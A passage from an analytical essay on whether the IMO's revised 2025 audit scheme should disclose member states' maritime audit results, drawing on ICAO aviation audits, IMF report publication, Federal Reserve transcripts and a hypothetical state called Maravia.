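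The booklet on the revised scheme gives the official case for change. When auditors followed up on the first round, they found notable progress in some states, but the number of shortcomings effectively closed "remained limited". Some states had not reported progress on every finding, and the IMO had no structured way to deal with a government that lost interest after the audit.

The booklet presents greater transparency as one of several remedies, along with continuous monitoring and closer links between audits and technical assistance. The reasoning seems to be that a government is more likely to carry out its plan if other governments can see whether it has, but the booklet offers no evidence for this. It also names limited resources as a cause of the poor follow-up. Disclosure alone won't provide money to a ministry that can't afford surveyors, though it could help if a donor reads the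 report and offers to pay.

Objections are harder to trace because IMO's *Council, 134th session (C 134), 7 to 11 July 2025* (2025) records the decision to approve the text but not the arguments on either side. The concessions in the final rules give some idea of governments' concerns. Publication of the reports remains voluntary, the new public graph offers only "limited" information, and a state can have sensitive or classified material removed before other governments see its report. The procedures describe the audit report as "a very sensitive document", as they did in 2013.

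These concessions came as the IMO was opening up its own proceedings. In July 2024, between the working group's first and second meetings, the Council decided to live-stream its plenary meetings and release its documents to the public (Schuler, 2024, *IMO Embraces Live-Streaming and Public Access to Documents in Boost to Transparency*). Member states seem to have been more willing to make their debates public than their audit results.

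A dispute at the Council in July 2026 shows why a government might fear misuse of its report. According to InterManager, Panama complained that detentions of its ships had risen suddenly, mostly in the ports of a single Asia-Pacific state and during an unrelated trade dispute. Panama said that in one month its ships accounted for more than half of all detentions in the region. China replied that its inspections followed the law and did not target any country.

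InterManager's account of the exchange does not mention audits, but a government looking for a reason to hold another country's ships could find one in a list of unresolved audit findings. The same list would help an honest inspector decide which ships to board, so withholding it has a drawback too. The IMO's revised framework has no equivalent of ICAO's 2011 code of conduct, which guards against misuse.

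### What other governments will receive

The final report and the summary are only part of what an audit produces. The next table covers the other documents.

| Document | 2013 rules | 2025 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report and audit records | Confidential | Confidential |
| Corrective action plan | Governments or the public, if the state authorises it | All governments; the public if the state authorises it |
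| The state's own report on its progress | Governments or the public, if the state authorises it | All governments; the public if the state authorises it |
| Follow-up report, in which auditors confirm what the state has fixed | Governments or the public, if the state authorises it | All governments; the public if the state authorises it |
| Status report on each state's corrective action plan | None | Goes to the IMO Council |
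| Graph of the state's level of implementation | None | The public, without authorisation |
| Anonymous digest | Goes to IMO bodies | Goes to IMO bodies |

The IMO will now show governments more than ICAO does in one respect. It will send every government each audited state's corrective action plan, and it will attach to the final report the questionnaire in which the state described its own staff, laws and procedures. ICAO needs a state's consent to share its self-assessment and most corrective action plans. If the state and the auditors could not settle a disagreement about a finding, the IMO's final report will include both opinions.

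If Maravia's next audit finds that nobody has checked the survey company since 2018, a port authority abroad will be able to read the finding, the promised remedy and its planned completion date. Maravia has up to three years after the audit to complete its plan. In the meantime it reports on its own progress, and the IMO passes on these reports without checking them. Auditors normally verify the work three or four years after the audit, mainly by examining documents, so until then other governments usually have to rely on Maravia's own account of what it has done.

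Other governments may also have to wait to learn of a serious problem, because the IMO releases the executive summary report only after the audited state accepts it, and the interim report stays confidential. The framework has no equivalent of ICAO's fifteen-day procedure for significant safety concerns. If the auditors found that Maravia was certifying ships that nobody had inspected, they would tell Maravia at once, but the rules provide no fast way to warn the ports where those ships were due.

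The new right of access is also inconsistently drafted. The procedures still include a sentence from 2013: "Only the audited State has the right to authorize the release of reports." This contradicts the clauses under which the final report goes to all member states. The 2013 sentence is probably a leftover, because in the new model memorandum a footnote makes the paragraph on release to the public optional, but the paragraph on release to governments has no such footnote.

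A government could still resist disclosure to some extent. Most of the disclosure clauses use "should", the memorandum creates no legal obligations, and the IMO can't start an audit until the state signs it. The treaties oblige the state to have the audit, so it could not refuse to sign forever, but it could use the negotiation to argue about what the IMO will release.

### What the public will see

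The only new document that every audited state must make public is a graph on an IMO website. It gives a percentage for each of nine areas, including legislation, enforcement, casualty investigation and the oversight of recognized organizations. In the booklet's sample graph, the nine scores range from 20% to 86%, and a line marks the state's overall level of implementation, 58%.

That overall figure is the simple average of the nine scores. ICAO's overall score gives every question equal weight, so areas with more questions affect it more. If the IMO's real graphs follow the sample, a state's reporting to the IMO will count for as much as its control and survey of ships. The nine bars are therefore more informative than the line, and a state's shipping percentage is not comparable with its aviation percentage.

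A journalist in Maravia's capital might see a bar at 40% for the oversight of recognized organizations, the companies that survey the country's ships. She would learn that something was wrong with the way her government supervises them, but she would need the final report, which Maravia can still withhold, to learn that it had failed to check one of them for ten years. The auditors couldn't tell her either. Under both the old and the new procedures, they may give interviews only with the state's consent and with one of its officials present, and they may explain only their mandate and objectives.

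She might find more in the Council's papers. Under the new rules the secretariat will issue regular status reports on how far each state has carried out its corrective action plan, which the Council will review, according to the booklet. Unlike the digests, these reports deal with individual states. The Council now makes its documents public and streams its meetings, so unless the IMO restricts access to the status reports, anyone could find out which governments are behind with their plans, including governments that refused to publish their audits. The framework doesn't settle whether access will be restricted. It requires a state's authorisation before the IMO publishes the state's own progress report, but sets no such condition for a status report to the Council.

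### The timetable to 2036

The second round starts in July 2027, so no government has yet received another state's final report under the new rules. The IMO has published only a sample graph. Reports from the first round will presumably stay confidential unless the states release them, because those states were promised this in the memoranda they signed.

The results for all states will take almost a decade to appear. Under the 2013 rules, each state was due for an audit at least every seven years, and the new rules extend the cycle to nine. The IMO plans about 40 audits by the middle of 2029 and expects to finish the round in December 2036.

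Some of the countries with large ship registers come late in the schedule. The Marshall Islands is due to be audited between July 2031 and June 2033, and Liberia and Malta in the two years after that. Panama, which told the Council in July 2026 that its register was the largest in the world, is in the last group, due between July 2035 and December 2036. If the IMO draws its graphs only from second-round audits, the public won't see Panama's before July 2035.

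A graph may also be out of date. The auditors will update their record of a state's compliance after the follow-up, but the rules do not require the IMO to redraw the public graph at that point. A graph based on a 2027 audit could still be on the website in the mid-2030s, so a state that had fixed most of its problems by 2031 would have good reason to publish its follow-up report voluntarily.

The first graphs will probably make shipping authorities look worse than they are on average, because within each group the IMO starts with the states that have the most outstanding shortcomings. A shortcoming is outstanding until the auditors confirm that the state has corrected it. A state gets a lighter audit if the information it submits beforehand gives it an average of 70% on three indicators.

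The IMO has already applied this order to the first group of 40 states and published the result. Somalia, Syria, Iran and Israel are at the top, and Iran and Israel are there after their first-round audits were postponed. Azerbaijan is at the bottom. The list is only a rough guide to performance, because the Secretary-General can change audit dates to avoid cyclones or religious holidays, and a state may have a high count because it never sent in its evidence. Even so, it gives the public an approximate ranking of governments by unresolved shortcomings, including governments that did not agree to publish their reports.

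## Whether publication makes states and auditors less candid

Supporters of confidentiality expect it to make audits more candid, which can mean more candor from the aviation authority, its staff or the auditors. In Maravia, the authority might describe its follow-up system in its self-assessment, long before the visit, as it really works or as it works on paper. During the visit, an inspector might tell the auditors that her director discouraged her from pursuing the fourteen defects at the largest airline, or she might keep quiet. If she tells them, the auditors might include her account in their report, or write only that the files were incomplete.

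The argument for confidentiality has four premises:

1. Auditors depend on information that officials volunteer.
2. Officials hold back because they fear exposure.
3. Confidentiality removes that fear.
4. Fuller information leads to better correction.

The argument holds only if all four assumptions are true. If auditors could find everything in the files, they wouldn't need anyone's trust, and a promise to keep the audit from the public would do little to reassure an inspector who mainly fears her own director.

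Nobody seems to have measured whether aviation officials became less frank after ICAO's members agreed to publication in 2006. The best evidence comes from economic policy, where two institutions made their records public and researchers studied what changed.

### What auditors can find without a confession

IMO auditors read documents, interview staff and examine procedures. They make a finding when "objective evidence", which the IMO defines as information that someone can verify, indicates that the state does not comply. An official's admission is therefore not enough unless the auditors can verify it. It is probably more useful as a tip about which of several thousand files to open.

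ICAO puts more of the burden of proof on the state, because it treats missing evidence of compliance as a deficiency, so a state loses points if its officials stay silent. The IMO's definition requires auditors to have evidence of a failure, which means silence can help the state. The difference is smaller in practice, because many of the requirements are about keeping records, and a missing record is itself evidence of a failure. Even so, the IMO seems to depend more than ICAO on officials being frank.

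Auditors need candid people to explain the causes of the problems they find. The files in Maravia show that nobody recorded a check on the repairs, but they don't show why. The authority may have too few inspectors, or the director may have friends at the airline, and hiring two more inspectors would solve only the first problem. Seychelles complained in 2006 that the audits checked for systems that existed on paper. If that is right, auditors need candid people all the more, because paperwork is the easiest thing for a weak authority to get right.

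### What officials hold back

The closest comparison is with the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which reviews the economic policies of its member countries. A team of IMF economists, led by a mission chief, visits the country, talks with its finance ministry and central bank, and writes a report for the IMF's Executive Board, whose directors represent the member governments. The IMF kept these reports private until a pilot project in 1999, and since 2004 it has generally published them unless the government objects. *Transparency Policy*, Mannathoko's background study for the IMF's independent evaluators, collects a decade of surveys on the effects of publication.

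Most officials in the pilot countries said in 2000 that their talks with the IMF had continued as usual. Officials from countries outside the pilot expected publication to undermine the IMF's role as a confidential adviser. The first group may have learned from experience that there was little to fear, or the governments with the least to hide may have volunteered. Two years later, about three-quarters of the national authorities that answered a survey, and 70% of mission chiefs, also saw no harm to the frankness of the talks. Only 26 of a possible 370 authorities replied, and the IMF left them out of its later reviews of the policy, up to 2009.

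When the independent evaluators asked the authorities a more specific question, almost a third said that worry about public disclosure limited their willingness to discuss sensitive issues with the IMF or ask its advice. Half of those from large emerging economies said so. In an earlier evaluation, in 2007, some authorities admitted to withholding data or keeping subjects off the agenda, mostly because they feared that the information would reach the Board or the public. These results don't contradict the earlier surveys, because an official can be frank about the subjects she discusses and still avoid others.

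Candour also depends on who will read the report. Almost none of the authorities in the evaluators' survey worried about IMF staff, management or the Board seeing their information, except in Asia and the Pacific, where one in five did. Although the Board represents governments, this is weak evidence that the IMO can send full reports to all its members without losing much candour. Unlike IMF directors, the governments that read aviation and shipping audits can ban an airline or hold a vessel in port, so officials may fear those governments more than they fear the public.

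How a body runs its reviews seems to matter too. Carraro, Conzelmann and Jongen (2019), in *Fears of Peers?*, surveyed and interviewed participants in five systems in which states review each other. The pressure from other states and the public varied between the systems. The institutional set-up and the participants' acceptance of such pressure explained this variation better than the subject of the review did. The IMF's results may therefore not hold for ICAO, and ICAO's may not hold for the IMO.

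All these surveys rely on people's judgement of their own frankness. The US central bank, the Federal Reserve, provides a rare record of what people said before and after they knew that others would read it. Its interest-rate committee has taped its meetings since the 1970s to help staff write the minutes, and the members believed that staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 the chairman, Alan Greenspan, revealed that the archives held full transcripts. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish them, with a five-year delay for new meetings. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would produce "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

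*Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (Meade and Stasavage, 2008) tested this by coding what each participant said about Greenspan's proposals between 1989 and 1997. After 1993 participants were less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, even after allowing for economic conditions. Their votes did not change. Meade and Stasavage point out that this is what one would expect if publishing the transcripts caused the change in discussion, because the votes had always been public. *The FOMC*, an analysis of the transcripts, reports a disagreement rate of about 30% in discussions of the short-term interest rate, compared with an official dissent rate of only 7.5%.

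Hansen, McMahon and Prat (2018), in *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC*, used software to analyse the same transcripts and found a gain as well as a loss. They followed 19 members who served both before and after the change. The meetings became less like conversations and more like a series of prepared speeches. When discussing what to do with interest rates, the average member used 30% more words after 1993 but made 16% fewer statements and asked 29% fewer questions. Members also quoted 45% more numbers.

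The economy was changing in those years as well, so Hansen and colleagues compared newer members with veterans at the same meetings. Newer members have more of a reputation to build, and publication should affect them more. The comparison takes this form:

y = member effect + meeting effect + η × experience + φ × (after 1993 × experience) + error

Here y is a measure of how a member spoke at a meeting, such as the number of statements, and experience is the member's years in the Federal Reserve system. "After 1993" equals 1 once the members knew about publication and 0 before. The member effect accounts for personal habits, and the meeting effect accounts for whatever influenced everyone that day. The coefficient φ measures how much publication changed the difference between newcomers and veterans. For statements in the policy discussion, φ was 0.082. A newcomer therefore cut back by about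 1.6 more statements per meeting (20 × 0.082) than a colleague with 20 more years of experience.

Newcomers also asked fewer questions and covered a narrower range of topics in that discussion. But in the earlier part of the meeting, on the state of the economy, which members prepare for in advance, newcomers cited more figures and covered a wider range of topics than before. Their colleagues, including Greenspan, also became more likely to take up the newcomers' topics later. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publication made members prepare better, and that this benefit was at least as large as the harm from conformity.

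That conclusion depends on treating influence as a sign of useful information. A newcomer counts as influential if others later discuss the same subjects, which could happen after a well-researched speech that avoided controversy. The result on dissent is also less certain than the one on style. When Hansen and colleagues used Meade and Stasavage's measure of voiced dissent in their own comparison, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the result was not statistically significant.

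Like those meetings, an audit interview is partly prepared and partly unscripted. ICAO publishes its questions in advance, so Maravia's officials can prepare, and the prospect of publication may well lead them to bring better records. But the inspector's remark about her director is unscripted, and the transcripts suggest that publication would discourage remarks like it. Delaying publication might not prevent this, since the committee members changed their behaviour even though nobody would read their words for five years.

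But the Federal Reserve published each member's words under the member's name, and neither ICAO nor the IMO does anything like that. An audit body can share its findings and keep the conversations behind them confidential, as the IMO will with its audit records.

Keeping audit records from outsiders, however, protects a government's reputation much better than it protects a whistleblower, because under the IMO's framework the audited state can see the records. If the auditors write down an official's complaint about a superior, the superior may be able to read it. Even an unsigned remark is easy to trace in a maritime office with six employees.

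Fuller information does not automatically lead to correction either. A minister may already know that the director protects the airline, and may prefer it that way. A confidential report would then describe the problem accurately without giving the minister a new reason to solve it.

### What the authors soften

At the IMF, publication appears to have done more damage to the written reports than to the talks. Mannathoko collects these results from surveys of mission chiefs, who are responsible for the reports:

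| Survey | What mission chiefs reported |
|---|---|
| 2002 | Half felt more pressure for corrections and deletions because of publication |
| 2005 | More than a quarter of 73 had withheld information or significantly diluted messages on central issues |
| 2008 | 40% felt that the expectation of publication constrained a candid report to some degree |
| 2009 | More than a third felt constrained in drafting candid reports |
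| 2011 | Half felt that the expectation of publication constrained a candid report |
| Independent evaluation | 57% felt pressure to dilute reports to avoid upsetting the authorities |

The questions differ too much for these figures to show a trend. The highest figure is also the least informative about publication, because a mission chief who has to return to the same ministry next year has a reason not to upset its officials even if the report is never published. The questions from 2008 and 2011 are more useful because they were directly about publication. They still measure what the chiefs felt, and some who felt constrained may have written frank reports anyway.

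In 2002, IMF staff also compared 117 published reports with 97 unpublished ones and found little difference in the number of sensitive issues covered. They acknowledged that they had not compared how the reports covered those issues, which is where one would expect the softening. Staff could discuss the exchange rate in a report, for example, without writing that the government's policy was failing.

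The best evidence of softened reports is the changes governments requested. The IMF allows corrections of factual errors and passages that misrepresent the government's views. Between January 2006 and June 2009, it corrected 93% of the published reports on advanced economies, 71% of those on emerging economies and 44% of those on low-income countries. IMF staff judged that about a quarter of the changes broke these rules and toned down the message.

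Powerful countries were better at getting their reports changed. For its 2009 review, the IMF sampled the most heavily corrected reports and compared countries that had their own director on the Executive Board with countries that shared one. Reports on the first group contained an average of seven corrections that the rules did not allow, compared with one for the second group. Staffing probably explains part of the gap, since a large finance ministry can assign several people to go through a draft line by line. Officials from large advanced economies were also the least likely to want reassurance about confidentiality during the talks. They may have felt free to speak because they knew they could get the report changed afterwards.

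Some of the candor moved out of the reports. In 2008, 44% of the authorities that answered an IMF survey said they received more candid messages separately from the report, and in 2011 about a third said so, mostly in conversation. This may be good enough for the audited government, which still hears the unpleasant news, but other governments don't hear it, and neither does the next team of auditors if it relies on the file.

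Similarly, Calomiris (2020) argues that committee members at the Federal Reserve now negotiate potentially embarrassing disagreements outside the meeting. The governors, who sit on the central board in Washington, cast 208 dissenting votes from 1957 to 2013, but only four in the last twenty of those years. Publishing the transcripts can't easily explain this decline, since the votes were public all along and Meade and Stasavage found no change in them up to 1997. But the decline shows that a public record of votes may reveal little about what a committee thinks.

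The most recent IMF surveys are more favourable to publication. The IMF's *2024 Review of the Fund's Transparency Policy and Open Archives Policy* (2024) reports answers from 109 mission chiefs and 74 national authorities. Of the chiefs, 80% agreed that the policy protects the candour and independence of staff analysis, and 74% reported no pressure from governments or their directors to water down reports. Yet 48% of the authorities thought that political sensitivities might have made reports less candid. The IMF was also asking its own staff about its own policy, whereas the evaluators who found that 57% felt pressure were independent of its management.

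These answers are now hard to test against the reports, because hardly any unpublished ones are left to compare. From 2014 to 2022 the IMF left only 65 of 1,628 country papers unpublished, and eleven countries accounted for 41 of them. One mission chief surveyed for the 2009 review commented that "knowing authorities never publish allowed for a candid staff report". If that is generally true, most readers will never see the more candid reports.

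The IMF tries to limit the damage with a narrow test for what a government may delete. Under the rules that Mannathoko describes, the information must not already be public, must matter in the near term (for example, the next twelve months), and must be specific enough to risk disrupting markets. A government can also remove details of policies it has not yet announced, but it can't remove a passage because it is politically embarrassing. The IMF's *2026 Guidance Note on the Fund's Transparency Policy* (2026) keeps the exceptions for market-sensitive information and unannounced policies. In 2024, the Board also approved changes meant to protect the independence of staff analysis and strengthen the rules for modifying documents (IMF, 2024). A test like this makes a deletion easier to refuse, but it doesn't stop authors from leaving sensitive material out of their drafts.

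Published scores can attract more pressure than published text, because a fall in rank is easy to understand. The World Bank's *Doing Business* reports ranked 190 economies by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. In 2021 a law firm hired by the Bank to investigate irregularities reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China in 78th place instead of 85th. The Bank ended the series in September 2021.

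The ranking was worth manipulating because the Bank published it. But the pressure also depended on the Bank's leaders then asking the governments of the countries it ranked for more capital. Audit bodies have a similar weakness whether they publish or not. Governments nominate the IMO's auditors, and the audited state has to agree to the members of its team. An auditor who hopes for more assignments has some reason to be gentle, even in a report that few people will read. Releasing the findings along with the score is a partial safeguard, because readers can check whether the findings support the score. Under the IMO's new rules, only governments are guaranteed the access to do this.

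### What states claim about themselves

A state may also have reasons unrelated to publication to overstate its performance. In its second round of audits, the IMO will offer a lighter "limited on-site audit" to states whose information looks good enough. The IMO will decide which states qualify six months before each audit, so the first eligibility assessments should take place around January 2027.

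The audit team calculates three percentages:

- **Verification index indicator:** the share of planned corrective actions from the last audit that the state has completed.
- **Gap analysis indicator:** the share of applicable treaty obligations for which the state's information indicates compliance, including the national law that covers each one.
- **Questionnaire indicator:** the share of applicable questions about the state's organisation and procedures for which its answers indicate compliance.

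The state qualifies if the average is 70% or more. The gap analysis and the questionnaire both start from the state's own answers. Suppose Maravia has completed half of its corrective actions, and describes its laws and procedures generously enough to score 80% on the gap analysis and 85% on the questionnaire:

(80 + 50 + 85) ÷ 3 = 71.7

Maravia gets the lighter audit. Now suppose that its officials answer more frankly, admitting that some obligations have no clear legal basis and that staff don't follow some of the procedures. The scores fall to 70% and 75%:

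(70 + 50 + 75) ÷ 3 = 65

Maravia gets a full audit. Its ships and surveyors are the same in both cases, and so is its record of repairs.

Averaging the three figures also lets a state make up for a poor record by describing itself well. Maravia has completed half of its corrective actions, so it needs an average of 80% on the other two indicators to qualify. If it had completed 30%, it would need 90%, and a state that had completed only 10% could still qualify with perfect scores on the other two.

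According to the IMO's booklet on the scheme, the auditors check the state's answers to the questionnaire by looking at the national law it cites for each obligation, asking for clarification, and consulting the IMO's shipping database. They then grade each answer, and only those graded "adequate" count towards the score. But the IMO calls this a preliminary assessment, not a document-based audit. It should reveal if a law does not exist, but it is much less likely to reveal if nobody follows an existing procedure.

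A state that qualifies is still audited on its known problems. The auditors always examine the common part of the Code, and they can skip a section on flag, port or coastal duties only if it has no outstanding findings and the gap analysis and verified questionnaire both indicate compliance. Maravia's failure to check its survey company has been an open finding since 2018, so the section it falls under would stay in the audit. The audit could still miss weaknesses that the last auditors overlooked or that have developed since, and the auditors depend most on someone telling them about these. Under the procedures, if they notice signs of trouble in a section they had planned to skip, they can widen the audit only if Maravia agrees.

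Maravia therefore risks little by exaggerating. If the auditors see through its answers, they mark them down to 70% and 75%, and Maravia gets the full audit it would have got by being honest. If they don't, it gets the lighter one. Frank answers carry no immediate penalty, because a shortcoming that comes up during this assessment counts as a finding only if the auditors confirm it during the audit. That removes one reason to hide problems, but a state that admits too many still loses the lighter audit.

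Stricter checking of the answers would make a false answer less likely to succeed, but it would not worsen the consequences of being caught. States have less to gain from false answers under ICAO's approach, because ICAO raises a state's score only after accepting the evidence. The IMO could also send its auditors to a few randomly chosen sections that would otherwise qualify for exclusion, so that Maravia could not know which of its claims they would test on site. The rules on lighter audits do not provide for this.

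Other governments will receive the questionnaire along with the final report, which could discourage some false answers. Suppose Maravia claimed in its questionnaire that it inspects its survey company every year. A port authority that had just detained four Maravian ships with worthless survey certificates would have good reason to doubt the claim and could ask Maravia for the inspection reports.

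## Whether publication leads states to correct deficiencies

Publishing a finding leads a state to correct a deficiency only if somebody reads it and responds in a way that the audited government cares about, such as voting against it, restricting its airlines or offering to pay for improvements. The case for publication therefore depends on who responds. If foreign governments exert most of the pressure, sending them the reports would bring most of the benefit without publication.

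### Who could turn a finding into a correction

| Who responds | What they could do | Who needs to see the results |
|---|---|---|
| Voters and the press | Blame the minister responsible | The public |
| Airlines and insurers | Drop a partner airline from that country, or charge it more for cover | The public, unless companies get separate access |
| Other governments | Ask for explanations, inspect more often, or restrict airlines and ships | Other governments |
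| Donors | Pay for staff, training or equipment | The donor, to whom the state can show the report privately |
| Travellers and foreign regulators | Give a state credit for improving | The public for travellers, other governments for regulators |
| The audited regulator | Use the finding to demand money or powers from its own government | The ministers concerned, though outside pressure may help |

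Voters probably don't think much about aviation oversight until an aircraft crashes, but a published score gives journalists something simple to report. BusinessDay (2023), a Nigerian newspaper, reported that the country had scored 70% in its latest ICAO audit, a modest rise from 67.1% in 2016. In 2006, Bill Voss of ICAO complained that secrecy hid the heroes, by which he meant states that deserved this kind of credit.

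Other governments have more direct power. Blumenkron observes that if a state neglects its audit findings, it risks embarrassment, and other states may also exclude its airlines. A government considering this needs the details of the findings, which it can read on ICAO's secure website, so a public score wouldn't help it much.

Donors don't strictly need publication either. Blumenkron says the International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, needs evidence of tangible results when states ask it to fund technical help. A state could send its report to such a donor privately, but in 2006 the World Bank and the European Commission made consent to publication a condition of their support.

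The regulator itself may want the publicity. Rosenkrans found that several states blamed uncorrected deficiencies on a ministry or parliament that had not approved the necessary laws, or had not authorised the staff, training or money that the aviation authority had requested. Some authorities released excerpts from their audits to attract funds and technical help.

Suppose two more inspectors would cost Maravia $80,000 a year, and the finance ministry has refused to pay for them. The head of the aviation authority can show the finance minister a confidential audit report, but the minister can ignore it. If a neighbouring government reads the report and threatens to suspend flights that earn Maravian airlines $6 million a year, $80,000 looks small by comparison. The neighbour must see the report for this to work, but the report doesn't have to be public. If no neighbour cares about Maravia's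 flights, a newspaper story may be the authority's only way to embarrass the minister.

A director in this position also has a reason to be frank with the auditors, because the more clearly the auditors describe the fourteen defects at the largest airline, the stronger the case for hiring inspectors. Publication may therefore make an authority more candid when it wants more money, but less so when it wants to protect its reputation.

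### Aviation before and after 2006

The clearest improvement ICAO recorded came before it put any results on its public website, when other governments could read only summaries of the audits. ICAO first audited most states between 1999 and 2001, and its teams had returned to 152 of them by July 2004. According to Blumenkron, the average share of requirements that these states failed to implement fell from 29.3% to 13.3%.

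Some states improved substantially. Honduras cut its shortfall from 57.4% to 11.8%, and Venezuela from 60.7% to 11.7%. But Samoa's shortfall rose from 12.6% to 27.0%, and about 24% of states had progressed less than ICAO expected.

Blumenkron's figures show that states improved when ICAO audited them, gave other governments a summary and came back to check. She credits transparency with much of the improvement and calls it a "quasi-enforcement" power. But because ICAO did all three, the figures can't show how much the summaries contributed, or what effect public release would have.

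In a 2004 report to its Assembly, ICAO publicly named eight states that had not submitted a corrective action plan. By March 2006, seven of the eight still had no plan. In the meantime, the Council had approved its procedure for warning other governments about states with severe shortcomings and had written individually to the states without plans. By July 2008, only Micronesia remained on the list.

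Blumenkron writes that the situation "improved enormously" after the procedure began, but her notes record new plans from only two of the seven states, Equatorial Guinea and Guinea-Bissau. Four others seem to have come off the list because ICAO had audited them under its new method (the Central African Republic, Djibouti and Nauru) or had scheduled an audit (São Tomé and Príncipe). A new audit may lead a state to correct deficiencies, but it doesn't show that the state has done so.

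No consistent series of audit scores spans the 2006 Montreal conference, because ICAO had introduced a new audit method in 2005. The new audits covered all the safety-related annexes to the Chicago Convention, which contain the technical standards, while the earlier figures covered only three, on personnel licensing, aircraft operations and airworthiness. In April 2008 the average shortfall in the new round was 41.6% across 90 states, which reflected this wider scope rather than a sudden collapse in oversight.

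Scores have risen slowly in more recent years. According to ICAO (2025), average scores rose by 7.7 percentage points across the eight subject areas between 2014 and 2024. Among the critical elements, the score for qualified technical staff rose most, by 14.7 points. By the end of 2024, 133 of the 187 audited states had reached a score of 60%. ICAO published scores throughout the decade, so there is no group of states with confidential results for comparison.

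The latest audits are less encouraging. From 2022 to 2024, 25 audits produced a higher score than the state had before, by an average of 11.16 points, and 17 produced a lower one, by an average of 16.98 points. The average change was:

(25 × 11.16 − 17 × 16.98) ÷ 42 = −0.23

The states that ICAO audited therefore finished with almost the same average score as they had started with. ICAO chooses states partly by risk, so these may have been more likely than others to decline. The global average can still rise, because ICAO also adds points when it verifies that a state has corrected earlier findings, and it carried out 31 separate validation exercises in those three years.

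Publication has not led states to correct all of the most urgent problems either. ICAO identified eleven significant safety concerns between 2022 and 2024, and states resolved five. These are the only individual problems that ICAO makes public, so publicity should have the most effect on them. But they are also serious by definition, and some may take longer to fix.

Accident rates don't establish whether publishing audits leads states to correct deficiencies. ICAO has compared the number of fatal accidents since 1999 with the number it would expect if the accident rate had stayed at its lowest level of the previous 25 years. Accidents fell steadily while traffic grew, and ICAO calls the transparency of its audits "instrumental" in making aviation the safest form of transport. But this comparison can't separate the effect of the audits from that of better aircraft, better training or anything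 else that changed after 1999, and ICAO acknowledges that several initiatives contributed.

Regional accident rates also complicate any link between publication and safety. Blumenkron reports that the worldwide rate of fatal accidents fell from 1.3 per million departures in the late 1990s to 0.8 in 2000–2004, while Africa's rate rose from 3.6 to 5.0 over roughly the same period. IATA's separate figures for Western-built jets show African losses falling from 9.21 per million flights in 2005 to 4.31 in 2006, but many states had released nothing for most of that year. Annual rates for small regions also vary widely. The rate for Russia and its neighbours was zero in 2005, 8.60 in 2006 and zero again in 2007.

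### Shipping, and why the two schemes can't settle the question

There is less evidence on maritime audits. The IMO has admitted that states corrected only a limited number of shortcomings after the first round, but when it announced the end of that round, it did not give the share of corrective actions that states had completed.

Aviation may have done better than shipping because ICAO gave governments a summary of every audit, while the IMO let states withhold theirs. If so, the benefit came mainly from sharing the summaries with other governments, since aviation's big improvement came before public release.

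The ICAO and IMO audit schemes differ in too many other ways for a comparison to show whether publication leads states to correct deficiencies. ICAO's audits began 17 years before the IMO's compulsory ones, and the IMO published no scores for individual states in its first round, so there are no equivalent figures to compare with ICAO's percentages. The IMO also relies on auditors nominated by governments, while ICAO uses both its own staff and experts on loan from governments.

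The industries also respond differently. An airline usually needs permission from particular countries to fly its routes, and it can't easily move to another country when its home regulator gets a bad reputation. A shipowner can often register a vessel under a different flag. A careless flag state may therefore lose shipowners who want to avoid trouble in port, but it may also attract those who want cheap and undemanding supervision.

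Both industries also face outside pressure that has little to do with the audit bodies' disclosure rules. The US Federal Aviation Administration has rated foreign aviation authorities since 1992, after an Avianca airliner from Colombia crashed near New York in 1990. It places authorities that meet ICAO's standards in Category 1 and the others in Category 2. In 1994 the US government published its findings and encouraged passengers to choose American airlines where it considered foreign oversight deficient. Twenty states were in Category 2 by June 2008.

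These ratings sometimes differed from ICAO's results. ICAO found no remaining shortfall in Paraguay in 2001, yet Paraguay was in Category 2 in 2008. Hungary had a shortfall of 23.7% in 2003 but was in Category 1. Standards can slip in seven years, so this doesn't prove the ratings were wrong. Blumenkron also cites legal scholar Paul Dempsey's account of Venezuela, which regained a passing grade in 2006 after threatening to halt flights by US airlines. A state may therefore have improved its rating by bargaining rather than by correcting its oversight.

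The effect of publication is hard to separate from that of European airline bans. The European Union adopted its rules for a common list of banned airlines in December 2005, three months before the Montreal conference, and by July 2008 it had banned 156 airlines from 13 states. A government that improved its oversight after 2006 might have been responding to ICAO's public chart, but it might equally have feared that its airlines would lose access to Europe.

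In March 2008 ICAO named six states that had refused consent to publication. Kiribati, Swaziland and Zimbabwe were in the American Category 2 by June, and airlines from Sierra Leone and Swaziland were on the European list in July. Even if oversight in these states had improved as soon as they consented, no one could have told which list had caused the improvement.

Under the Paris Memorandum of Understanding, port authorities in Europe and the North Atlantic publish details of the ships they detain. They have long graded flag states on white, grey and black lists according to their ships' detention records. A poor record brings more inspections, and ports can refuse ships that inspectors detain repeatedly. The detentions of Maravia's ships in Rotterdam were therefore public, even though Maravia could keep its 2018 IMO audit confidential.

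ICAO's security audits offer a closer comparison. They cover mostly the same states as its safety audits and use eight similar critical elements, but the public can't see a country's results. At the end of 2024 the average score was 72.0% for security oversight and 67.7% for safety. The two audits use different questions, so the gap means little, but the scores give no sign that states neglect an audit because the public can't read it. But states postponed 34 security activities from 2022 to 2024 and only ten safety activities, which might mean that they feel less pressure to undergo the less public audit.

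The IMO's new rules could eventually provide better evidence. They will take effect for different states at different times between 2027 and 2036, so researchers could check whether states complete more of their corrective actions once the rules apply to them. Researchers would have to account for the order of the audits, which gives priority to states with many outstanding shortcomings, and for the continuous monitoring that begins at the same time.

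### What publication did in Brazilian towns

Brazil came closer to a real experiment in 2003, when the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing how they spent federal money. A team of 10 to 15 auditors examined the accounts and checked whether schools, medicines and other purchases existed. The government sent the reports to prosecutors and the municipal legislature, posted summaries online and gave them to the media.

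In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians* (2008), Ferraz and Finan used the timing of the lottery to study how audit results affected voters. They looked at 373 municipalities whose mayors could run for re-election in 2004. Auditors visited all of them, but some results came out before the election and others after it. They counted the cases of rigged procurement, diverted funds and inflated prices in each report, then compared mayors with the same number of violations. If the mayors whose results came out before the election did worse at the polls, the likely reason was that voters had learned about the violations in time.

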